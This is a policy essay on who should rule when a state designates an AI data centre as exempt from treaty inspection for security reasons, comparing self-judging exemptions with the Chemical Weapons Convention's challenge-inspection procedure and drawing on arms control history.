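# Who decides when a state says an AI facility is exempt from treaty inspection on security grounds

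## What a security designation does and how a dispute over it begins

A security designation is a state's formal claim that, for reasons of national security, a facility is exempt from inspection under a treaty or open only to restricted inspection. Arms control treaties often depend on inspections, but most governments have buildings they don't want foreigners to enter. This conflict would be awkward for a treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the computers that train a commercial chatbot can also serve an army or an intelligence agency. If one government declares a data centre off limits and another suspects that the treaty is being broken inside, someone has to decide whether inspectors can enter. That could be the state that made the claim, a council of member states, a panel of technical experts, or a court.

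As of December 2026, no AI treaty with inspections is in force. It is still undecided who would rule on a state's claim that a facility is exempt on security grounds, and most of the evidence on this question comes from drafts and from older law on chemical weapons, nuclear material and trade.

### Why inspectors would want to go in, and why a state might refuse

The argument for a treaty starts from risks that no country can contain alone. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three such risks to members of the UN Security Council in September 2026: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems.

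Proposals tend to limit or monitor the computation used in a training run, the long stretch of processing that turns data into a finished model, because inspectors can count chips but cannot count risks. A large run needs thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and months of coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is complete. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) defends training computation as a near-term target for verification on these grounds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that governance of the most capable models could concentrate on five to ten companies. It adds that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use (civil and military) goods that nuclear exporters control. Under the paper's scheme, operators would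 report how their chips are used, and inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the reports matched what was in the building.

Computation, though, is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms may let a run that stays under the limit produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, can gain abilities without a new training run. Daley concedes both points, and they are the main reason to inspect developers as well as data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes putting human auditors inside the leading American and Chinese laboratories to watch for forbidden training runs and research. It argues that much of this would be easy because most AI companies already record their employees' screens. That seems right,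 but the same recordings would also be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

A government therefore has honest reasons to refuse. To establish that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what workload they are running. Daley points out that the answers would also reveal how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, say that advanced AI systems are now "viewed as strategic national assets". Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that data centres may become physical targets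 for adversaries seeking to harm a rival. A floor plan would be useful to such an adversary regardless of what the computers are doing.

A state that is breaking the treaty would also claim a security exemption, probably in the same words as a state with an honest reason. The two claims are hard to tell apart from outside the facility.

### What a designation changes

"Exempt on security grounds" can mean several things, and the differences matter more than the phrase suggests.

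The broadest kind of designation removes a site from the treaty. The state need not declare the site, inspectors have no right to visit it, and the treaty's limits on training may not apply there. This gives the state freedom of action as well as secrecy.

A designation can instead limit inspectors' access while leaving every obligation in place, including the limits on training. Inspectors still come, but the state may cover equipment, close certain rooms, restrict which records they read or insist on escorts. Arms control lawyers call these negotiated limits "managed access". They are meant to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

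The remaining option is to change the method of checking, so that nobody enters the protected rooms and the state instead provides power readings, sealed logs, or chips that use cryptography to attest how much work they have done without disclosing what the work was. Watching a sensitive site from its edge has a Cold War precedent. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts that, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A missile factory is plainly a military site, but neither government took that as a reason to keep inspectors away altogether.

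Monitoring the factory gate suited Votkinsk because a missile has to leave on a large vehicle. A trained model is a file, so watching a data centre's gate would show chips arriving but very little of what they produced. A substitute method for AI therefore has to rely on measurements of the computation itself. It is not yet settled whether those measurements can be trusted when a state is determined to cheat.

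Much of the dispute over who should decide depends on what the designation does. If it removes a site from the treaty, a wrong decision in the state's favour can hide a violation indefinitely, whereas if it only changes how the site is inspected, a wrong decision leaves the other parties with somewhat less confidence, which they may recover by other means. A government might reasonably accept its rival's word that a room's windows should be covered, but not that the treaty doesn't apply in that room.

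### A data centre with 100,000 chips

In a hypothetical case, a private developer runs a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in its home country. It uses 70,000 of them to train and serve commercial models. The other 30,000 are in a separate hall, where it does contract work for the country's defence ministry. The home country and a rival both belong to a treaty with the rule that Daley uses as his test case. Parties must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and no such run may go ahead undeclared and unmonitored. The home country's government (the inspected state) issues a security designation for the defence hall, and the rival (the requesting state) disputes it.

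Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure that Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Suppose also that each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and that a training run puts 40% of that capacity to use. The 30,000 chips in the defence hall then deliver

30,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second,

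and they reach the threshold in about 96 days. The whole data centre would reach it in about 29. So the designated hall is big enough to break the treaty by itself, in a little over three months, while every chip on the commercial side behaves perfectly. Exempting "only the defence part" of a mixed site is a smaller concession on paper than in practice.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose on-site inspections when monitoring turns up an anomaly, when a member state asks, and routinely at the largest facilities. Any of these could bring inspectors to the defence hall and start the dispute. In Daley's scheme, a technical secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, receives records of chip use and compares them with chip inventories. Here the inventory would list 100,000 chips, while the records might account for only 70,000. The requesting state may also have its own intelligence, such as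 satellite images of the cooling plant or an estimate of the site's power use. None of this would prove a violation, because the other 30,000 chips could be running an existing model for military analysts, which the treaty permits, or training a new one, which it forbids unless the run is declared and monitored.

Timing affects how the designation looks. If a government lists the hall as protected when the treaty takes effect, before anyone has complained, it has at least not invented the claim to block a particular inspection. If it designates the hall two days after a request for access, others are likely to suspect that it did, although it may well have had good reasons not to disclose a secret facility in advance.

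The dispute then raises two questions that negotiators would do well to keep separate. The first is whether the hall qualifies for protection. The answer depends on the wording of the treaty's security clause, the defence contract, the hall's purpose and how much harm disclosure would do. The inspected state holds nearly all of that evidence, and some of it is secret on the same security grounds that are in dispute.

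Whether a hall deserves protection is a separate question from whether something prohibited is happening inside it. Chip records, power use, network traffic and the workload help answer the second question, but the defence contract hardly does. A genuine defence facility can still host an illegal training run, and a government can interpret "national security" too broadly to protect a company's trade secrets when nobody there has broken any rule. A decision that the hall deserves protection should therefore not count as a finding that the state is complying. If the treaty lets a designation remove the hall from inspection altogether, nobody will ever be able to make that finding.

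The question of protection can be left to politicians and the question of compliance to engineers only roughly, because compliance also involves judgements that are not purely technical. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than check whether a substance is present. Someone must also decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley reads both numbers as political choices about how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, since no seismologist had derived either one.

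### Where matters stand in late 2026

Existing AI law offers governments a model for the broadest kind of security exemption. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(2) of its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2024) provides that a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) places defence outside the convention altogether. Article 3 appoints nobody to review whether an activity is related to national security. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that, under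 the official explanatory report, the exemption applies whatever type of entity carries out the work, so it also covers contractors.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports that the convention has 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification so far, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

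The EU's own AI Act is narrower in one respect. *Article 2* of the Act, as amended in 2026, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as their use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", again regardless of who does the work. Under that wording, a model that the developer trained in the defence hall and later sold to businesses would not be excluded, because its use would no longer be exclusively military. However, an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, stresses how difficult it is to separate national security from public security, which covers ordinary policing. *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the military exclusion partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

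These clauses are weak evidence of what states would accept in an arms control treaty. The convention protects human rights and the AI Act regulates products, and neither lets one country's inspectors into another country's facilities. Both also leave out most research and development before release, which is when a large training run takes place. Either law can exclude defence and still serve its purpose, but a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous military or commercial breakthrough could not. Still, negotiators tend to copy wording that their governments have already accepted, and this wording would exclude the defence hall from the treaty.

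Diplomacy on AI has moved quickly in recent months, but not towards inspections between the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. A day later, at the Security Council, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the same meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to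 the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) contrasts his remark with an opposite position from China.

Washington and Beijing have agreed on much less. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue planned for November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but that neither side explained how this would work. Neither agreement gives anyone a right to inspect a data centre.

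Existing inspectorates cannot fill the gap. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has been studying how AI affects its own treaty, cannot make a private AI company submit its model evaluations for outside review. Others have proposed something stronger. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, has drafted a full agreement.

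### Who could decide

Better technology will not remove the need for someone to decide. Daley points out that a good cryptographic protocol can limit what a monitor learns, but it cannot determine whom the parties trust to judge ambiguous evidence. There are four candidates to decide the dispute over the hall.

The inspected state could decide for itself, in which case its designation would stand unless it withdrew it. A council of member states could vote to stop an inspection that would otherwise go ahead, as with the short-notice "challenge inspections" of the Chemical Weapons Convention, or to authorise one that otherwise would not, as in MIRI's draft. A technical panel acceptable to both governments could answer a defined question, such as whether the 30,000 chips carried out a training run above the threshold. Arbitrators or a court could instead hear both sides and give a binding ruling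 on whether the treaty's security clause covers the hall.

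## The case for leaving the decision to the designating state

Under the simplest rule, the designation of the defence hall stands until the home country withdraws it. The rival can complain, but nobody can overrule the designation. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging, because the state that invokes it also judges whether it applies. International tribunals have sometimes examined whether a state invoked such a clause in good faith, so negotiators who want no review at all would have to exclude good-faith review too.

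### Why a government would want the last word

Supporters of this rule argue that the designating state knows what its facility protects, while an outsider may not understand why a detail is dangerous without first learning other secrets. In 1932 the British Admiralty, which ran the navy, opposed inspections under a proposed disarmament agreement because inspectors might have discovered that some stocks of war material were dangerously low. It thought the shortage tolerable only as long as other countries did not know about it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, add that France was relying on a British guarantee against German attack, which would have been worth much less to the French if they had seen the shortage. Britain could not have justified its refusal to a panel of foreign reviewers without telling them about the shortage. A country whose defence AI facility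 stood half idle for lack of electricity would have the same difficulty.

States can also use inspections to spy. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so interviewing its staff about concealment could reveal a good deal about his security. Most of the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved that office or the presidential palaces. Iraq had good reason to fear for the regime's safety, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

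A treaty on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States and China, and supporters of self-judgement doubt that either would sign one that let a rival help decide which of its defence sites deserve protection. The American record supports that doubt, even though Washington usually argued for more inspection during the Cold War. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman describe a 1984 dispute inside the US government over inspections under the future Chemical Weapons Convention. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to propose unimpeded access to every military or government-owned facility. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not make proposals "it cannot itself accept". In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", and policymakers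 later concluded that their own country could not accept them.

Letting states judge their own exemptions would not be enough to bring the major powers into a treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a bargain in principle before anyone can usefully work out how to verify it.

### When no level of inspection works

Coe and Vaynman turn the worry about secrets into a formal argument for why arms control agreements are rare. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing not to build them, and inspectors could check that neither was cheating. But they argue that an inspection proving a state is complying may also show its rival how to attack it.

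In the model, state B may try to arm in secret while state A monitors it. An attempt costs B an amount *k* and has a probability λ of succeeding in any one period. A notices a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B lets inspectors in. B keeps to the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

*S* is the saving from the agreement, all of which A could offer B as a reward. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it, and δ discounts gains and losses that arrive a period later. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. A finds out if the attempt fails and A notices, or if it succeeds, since everyone in the model learns of a success. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, less the cost of the attempt.

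Better monitoring makes an agreement easier to sustain. If inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was arming, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors also see other things, and each increase in openness may improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Past a certain point, the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement, so the inspected state will not allow that much access.

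An agreement therefore needs a level of openness high enough to satisfy A and low enough to be safe for B, and there may not be one. Suppose A needs a 60% chance of catching an attempt, but access that gives A more than a 40% chance is unsafe for B. A compromise at 50% would give A too little assurance and still be unsafe for B.

Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst where a forbidden activity looks like a civilian one and the site holds other military secrets. In their example, the great powers between the world wars managed to limit large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies or newspapers would notice it. They failed to limit air forces, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. A data centre is as conspicuous as a shipyard, but the work inside is more like aircraft production, because civilian and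 forbidden uses are hard to tell apart, and the defence hall also holds military secrets.

### Three inspections or seven

In the talks on a nuclear test ban, two governments tried to find that middle level and failed. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the site of suspicious tremors. Soviet negotiators had at first accepted only voluntary inspections, which would have let the inspected state decide each time. They argued that compulsory visits would amount to espionage.

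Both sides changed their positions on the number of inspections several times before they deadlocked. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviets offered three and the Americans suggested 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer and said that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By late 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was again prepared to allow two or three a year, and believed that an American ambassador had hinted at accepting between two and four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the ambassador had mentioned only eight to ten, already down from twelve to twenty. In April 1963, in a private *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, he attributed the confusion to "an honest misunderstanding". By then the Americans were asking for seven, and the Soviets would not go above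 three.

Khrushchev's fear of spying seems to have been sincere. The US ambassador in Moscow reported in July 1962 that he was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their talks. A secret 1963 paper for the US arms control agency treated this as a reasonable military concern, since access to Soviet territory might reveal targets for a strike on Soviet forces. Kennedy offered precautions for the journey to each site, but admitted that a suspicious tremor might coincide with "a highly sensitive defense installation", which he called "a real problem". He believed the two sides could work out an arrangement for such cases, but did not propose one or suggest who would decide whether an installation was too sensitive to inspect.

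His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, found a way to avoid much of the problem. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35% in Kamchatka, remote areas with few important military sites. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two or three that the United States could use only in those areas. He thought this would deter secret tests about as well as a single quota of five or six. The areas could even be drawn to exclude the naval base at Petropavlovsk. The two governments would then have settled at least some of the exclusions before a particular tremor was in dispute, which is much easier than settling them afterwards.

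On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections and withdrew his earlier offer, as another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian recounts. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, again assured him that Washington had no plans to spy but, according to *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, saw no real value in arguing the point at length. They settled on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither side needed inspectors. Daley points out that the treaty left out underground tests, for which intrusive checks mattered most.

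Supporters of self-judgement can fairly say that demanding compulsory inspection would have produced no treaty, and that the partial treaty was better than nothing. But both countries went on testing underground for decades. The example is also less clear than it looks, because Wiesner was not sure that Moscow wanted a comprehensive ban at all. He thought Khrushchev might be driving a hard bargain, or might be unable to accept more than three inspections because of internal politics.

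### Civilian AI first

If governments will not open their defence sites, negotiators could write an AI treaty that excludes those sites from the start. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed rules of this kind in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, after checking how well they oversaw their own AI industries. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips. National regulators would deal with developers directly, which would make it easier to keep a leading laboratory's secrets within its own country.

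The proposal by Trager and colleagues covers all AI except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They gave three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private firms led the field "at least for now", with American companies investing about $47 billion in AI in 2022, against roughly $3 billion from the US government. Second, civilian rules looked feasible, since governments were already discussing them at home and could borrow from aviation and shipping. Third, arms control was slow and often failed. They also called for parallel work on governing military AI and hoped that civilian rules would serve as a testing ground.

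The nuclear deal with Iran is a respectable precedent for treating security-sensitive sites differently. Coe and Vaynman observe that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. They defend this as a bargain Iran could safely accept, and think imperfect monitoring may still have been enough.

For AI, the division works only if someone can tell which projects are civilian. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the observation that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and a large language model is an extreme case. Trager and colleagues distinguish the two by how people apply the technology, but a developer may not settle on the applications until long after training ends. It is also unclear whether a private company working under a defence contract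 is under the state's "direct authority". Daley's test case, published three years later, avoids the difficulty by covering any training run above the threshold on the chips subject to the agreement. But that rule also covers the defence hall, so the government's objections to inspecting it apply again.

### What an unreviewable claim could hide

Suppose the home country joins a treaty with a self-judged exemption, and the developer wants to train a large commercial model without declaring it. The developer moves the run into the defence hall and describes it as work under the existing contract. The run takes about 96 days, and from outside it looks like permitted military work. The developer then copies the finished model file to the commercial side and sells access to it. If 96 days is too long, the government can cut the time to 48 by designating another 30,000 chips, and nobody has the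 power to ask why the defence ministry needs them.

The government might have approved the designation in good faith and then failed to check what its contractor was doing. In that case, the rule protects the developer from its own government's treaty obligations.

Coe and Vaynman's argument explains why a state may refuse inspectors for honest reasons, but it also predicts that a rival will not accept a treaty that lets the state close a facility to them at will. Once the facility is closed, the rival has to rely on its own intelligence, and in their model such an agreement survives only if that intelligence is good enough to deter cheating. The superpowers were able to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections because satellites could count them, but satellites cannot see what a chip is computing.

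A government is also not always a good judge of its own secrets. The Soviet military long resisted inspections of missile sites. In the 1980s, the political leadership looked into this and concluded that the military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass the generals without much affecting the balance of power. American negotiators had meanwhile narrowed their demands to one production facility and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both sides accepted these narrower inspections, and the treaty left out "anytime anywhere" inspections. If a rule had made the first Soviet refusal final, negotiators would have had less reason to look for those methods.

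Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about secrecy in general. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so states might also accept disclosing the locations of data centres. Baker expects that the remaining worries about AI could shrink to a level that governments managed in the nuclear case, but this depends on a large condition, that engineers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Baker also gives a reason not to rely on sites that a state chooses to show. Early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, although all those weapons programmes were discovered or ended before they produced a bomb.

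### Good faith, reputation and the threat to leave

Defenders of the rule reply that states still face limits on what they can exempt, even if no one can review their decisions. States have a general duty to carry out treaties in good faith. A government that designates half its data centres will lose credibility in later negotiations, and its rival can retaliate by designating just as many or by leaving the treaty. A government that values the treaty therefore has reason to limit the exemptions it claims.

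Reciprocity is the strongest part of this reply. The designating state presumably joined the treaty to learn what its rival is doing, and each generous exemption it claims invites the rival to claim a matching one and hide something in return. This should discourage extravagant public claims. It does much less to deter a modest claim that conceals a run violating the treaty, because the rival cannot tell that claim from an honest one.

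Relying on reputation has the same difficulty, and can also lead to a state being punished for an honest refusal. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at concealment, so in 2002 they did not treat the lack of direct evidence for weapons programmes as a reason to doubt that the programmes existed. Iraq's record had made its honest refusals look dishonest. War followed in 2003, and Coe and Vaynman think inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have prevented it.

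A threat to leave the treaty deters only the violations that a state expects its rival to discover. Suppose that foreign intelligence has a 5% chance each month of discovering an undeclared training run in the hall, or about 14% over three months. If the home country keeps the benefit of the new AI model whenever the run goes undiscovered, the punishment would have to be six times the AI model's value to deter cheating. If some form of access raised the monthly chance to 50%, a punishment of one-seventh of that value would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show how heavily the threat depends on detection. The original model makes the rival more likely to find out, because it assumes that a state reveals its new weapons to gain bargaining power. A government could secretly use an AI model for intelligence work for years.

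A rival that left the treaty on a suspicion would also give up everything it gains from the agreement, possibly over a hall that was breaking no rule. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make agreements harder to sustain, since a state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. The restraint would affect some states more than others. In a country with a free press, an engineer who saw a commercial run in the defence hall might tell a journalist, whereas a more closed government would have less to fear from its staff.

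Coe and Vaynman see one possible solution, which is for a third party to enter the site and report only whether the state is complying. In principle, this would assure the rival and let the inspected state keep its secrets. But both states would have to trust the monitor to report any violation it found and to keep the other side's spies out of its teams, which the inspections in Iraq had failed to do.

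## The case for inspecting unless a council objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, provides for a third party of roughly this kind. A member state that suspects another of a violation can ask the convention's inspectors to make a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless the executive council, a committee of 41 member states, votes to stop it. This is a red-light rule, since the council can block an inspection but does not have to approve it. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the case for the rule rests on the treaty's text and the negotiators' reasons rather than on results.

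### No site is exempt

Article IX of the convention, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives a party the right to request an inspection of "any facility or location" on another party's territory, or anywhere else under that party's jurisdiction or control, whether or not the site has been declared. The OPCW, which runs the convention, says in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* that states may not refuse an inspection, whatever the nature of the location. Bertha (2021) adds in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the requesting state need not have suffered from the suspected violation itself.

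A government therefore cannot use a security designation to exempt a site from the CWC. It can raise security concerns only about what inspectors see on site. Military bases, weapons laboratories and intelligence buildings are all open to challenge inspections, and governments with many secrets have still joined.

### The request

Suppose the AI treaty copied this procedure and the rival wanted inspectors to see the defence hall with its 30,000 chips. The rival could first ask the home country for an explanation, which would be due within ten days. If it asked through the council instead and found the answer inadequate, the council could have a group of experts examine the available data. But the rival could also skip these steps and request an inspection immediately.

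*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists what a request must contain. The requesting state has to name the country to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and an observer it would like to send. It also has to describe the suspected violation, identify the relevant treaty provisions and supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors leave, which gives the inspected state less time to hide evidence.

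Providing "all appropriate information" does not require a state to hand over sensitive intelligence, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the American government's commentary on the text. The rival could point to the 30,000 chips missing from the records without revealing its satellite images or an informant.

The request goes simultaneously to the council and to the Director-General, who heads the technical secretariat. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required items and starts preparing a team, but does not assess whether the suspicion is well founded. The inspected state must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. If it has no seat on the council, this notice may be the first it officially hears of the request, and the council's time to object may already have run out.

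The staffing rules make it harder for spies to join the inspection team. No inspector on the team may be a national of either disputing state. A government can also reject individual inspectors when the secretariat circulates its list of candidates, but not after learning that an inspection is coming. The requesting state's observer, however, may well work for its defence ministry. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

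If the rival filed its request at 8 a.m. on a Monday and the secretariat gave notice a day later, the inspection could run as follows.

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | The rival files its request |
| Monday, 8 p.m. | The council's time to stop the inspection runs out |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | The secretariat tells the home country which site it will inspect |
| Tuesday, 8 p.m. | The inspectors land |
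| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | The home country starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Wednesday, 8 p.m. | The home country accepts the rival's perimeter or proposes another |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | The inspectors reach the perimeter |
| Sunday, 8 a.m. | The inspectors get access inside the perimeter |
| The next Wednesday, 8 p.m. | The inspectors finish |

In practice the team might arrive later. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts talked through an imaginary inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. In the scenario, the secretariat wanted to send 30 inspectors, but only two airlines flew there, each with one flight a day and ten free seats. The treaty's deadlines for access run from the team's arrival, so they don't limit delays caused by a shortage of seats.

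### Thirty-one votes

The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and preparations continue while it deliberates. Stopping it takes three quarters of all 41 members, which rounds up to 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members withhold theirs. Those 11 don't have to defend the request or even attend, because abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting to let the inspectors in.

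Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision, but on the plain wording, stopping the inspection still requires the votes of three quarters of *all* members. If one of the two states has a seat on the council, 40 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if ten of them do not vote to stop it. If both have seats, nine are enough. Although the exclusion applies to both states, it favours the requesting state, which would never have voted to stop its own inspection, while the inspected state loses a vote it would certainly have used.

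The 31 votes needed to stop an inspection would be hard to find. The council's seats go to regional groups: nine to Africa, nine to Asia, five to Eastern Europe, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, ten to Western Europe and countries such as the United States and Canada, and one that alternates between Asia and Latin America. If the United States challenged another council member, the nine remaining members of its group could ensure on their own that the inspection went ahead. China could rely less on its neighbours. The council members Tucker lists for 2002 include India, Iran, Japan and South Korea alongside China, and it is hard to imagine them voting as a bloc.

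The council's vote on Syria gives some idea of how high the threshold for stopping a challenge inspection is. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the council adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. That was one vote more than the two thirds of all members needed for most decisions of substance, but it would not have been enough to stop a challenge inspection.

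On a smaller council, the vote could become a formality. Suppose the AI treaty had a 12-member council made up of the United States and three close allies, China and three close allies, and four neutral countries, and that stopping an inspection took nine votes. If the United States asked to inspect a Chinese site, the other ten members could vote. The three American allies would not vote to stop the inspection, and the remaining seven members would be too few to stop it. The same would be true if China asked to inspect an American site. Two rivals who wanted to be sure of access to each other's sites might like that result, but the council would not really be judging their requests.

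The grounds for stopping an inspection are narrow as well. The council can do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Harm to the inspected state's security is not one of the grounds, so the home country could not properly ask the council to keep inspectors away because the hall does defence work. A request based on a gap of 30,000 chips in the records would hardly be frivolous. Members might still vote for political reasons and describe the request as abusive, but 31 governments would have to vote that way within half a day.

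### What the inspectors may see

The home country has much more control once the inspectors arrive. The two sides first settle the perimeter, the line around the site to be inspected. The rival proposes one in its request, and it must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, this prevents the rival from forcing its way into a building by drawing the line along the walls. The home country can propose a different perimeter, but it must contain everything inside the rival's. If the home country and the inspectors still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the home country's perimeter stands.

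The home country still can't use the argument to keep inspectors out indefinitely. It must give them access inside the rival's original perimeter within 108 hours of their landing, which makes five days including the 12 hours' notice. Most declared chemical facilities have to open within 27 hours of landing, partly because routine inspectors already visit them. An AI treaty could apply the shorter deadline to halls that a government had listed in advance as protected, since the government would have had time to prepare them.

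While the two sides negotiate, the inspectors can watch the exits, photograph departing vehicles and take air and soil samples from a 50-metre band outside the perimeter. They may not search people who leave or their private cars. These measures suit chemical weapons, which are bulky and leave residues, but would do little at a data centre, where a finished model is only a file. An AI treaty would have to add a rule about network traffic and preserving records. Otherwise the operators could use the five days to stop a forbidden training run and delete its files.

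Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate over which rooms to open, which records to produce and what equipment to use. This stage is called managed access, and it is the first at which a security claim has legal force. Part X requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on searches and property, but also lets it take any measures necessary to protect national security. It can remove papers, cover equipment, limit chemical tests to a yes-or-no answer about the relevant substances or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

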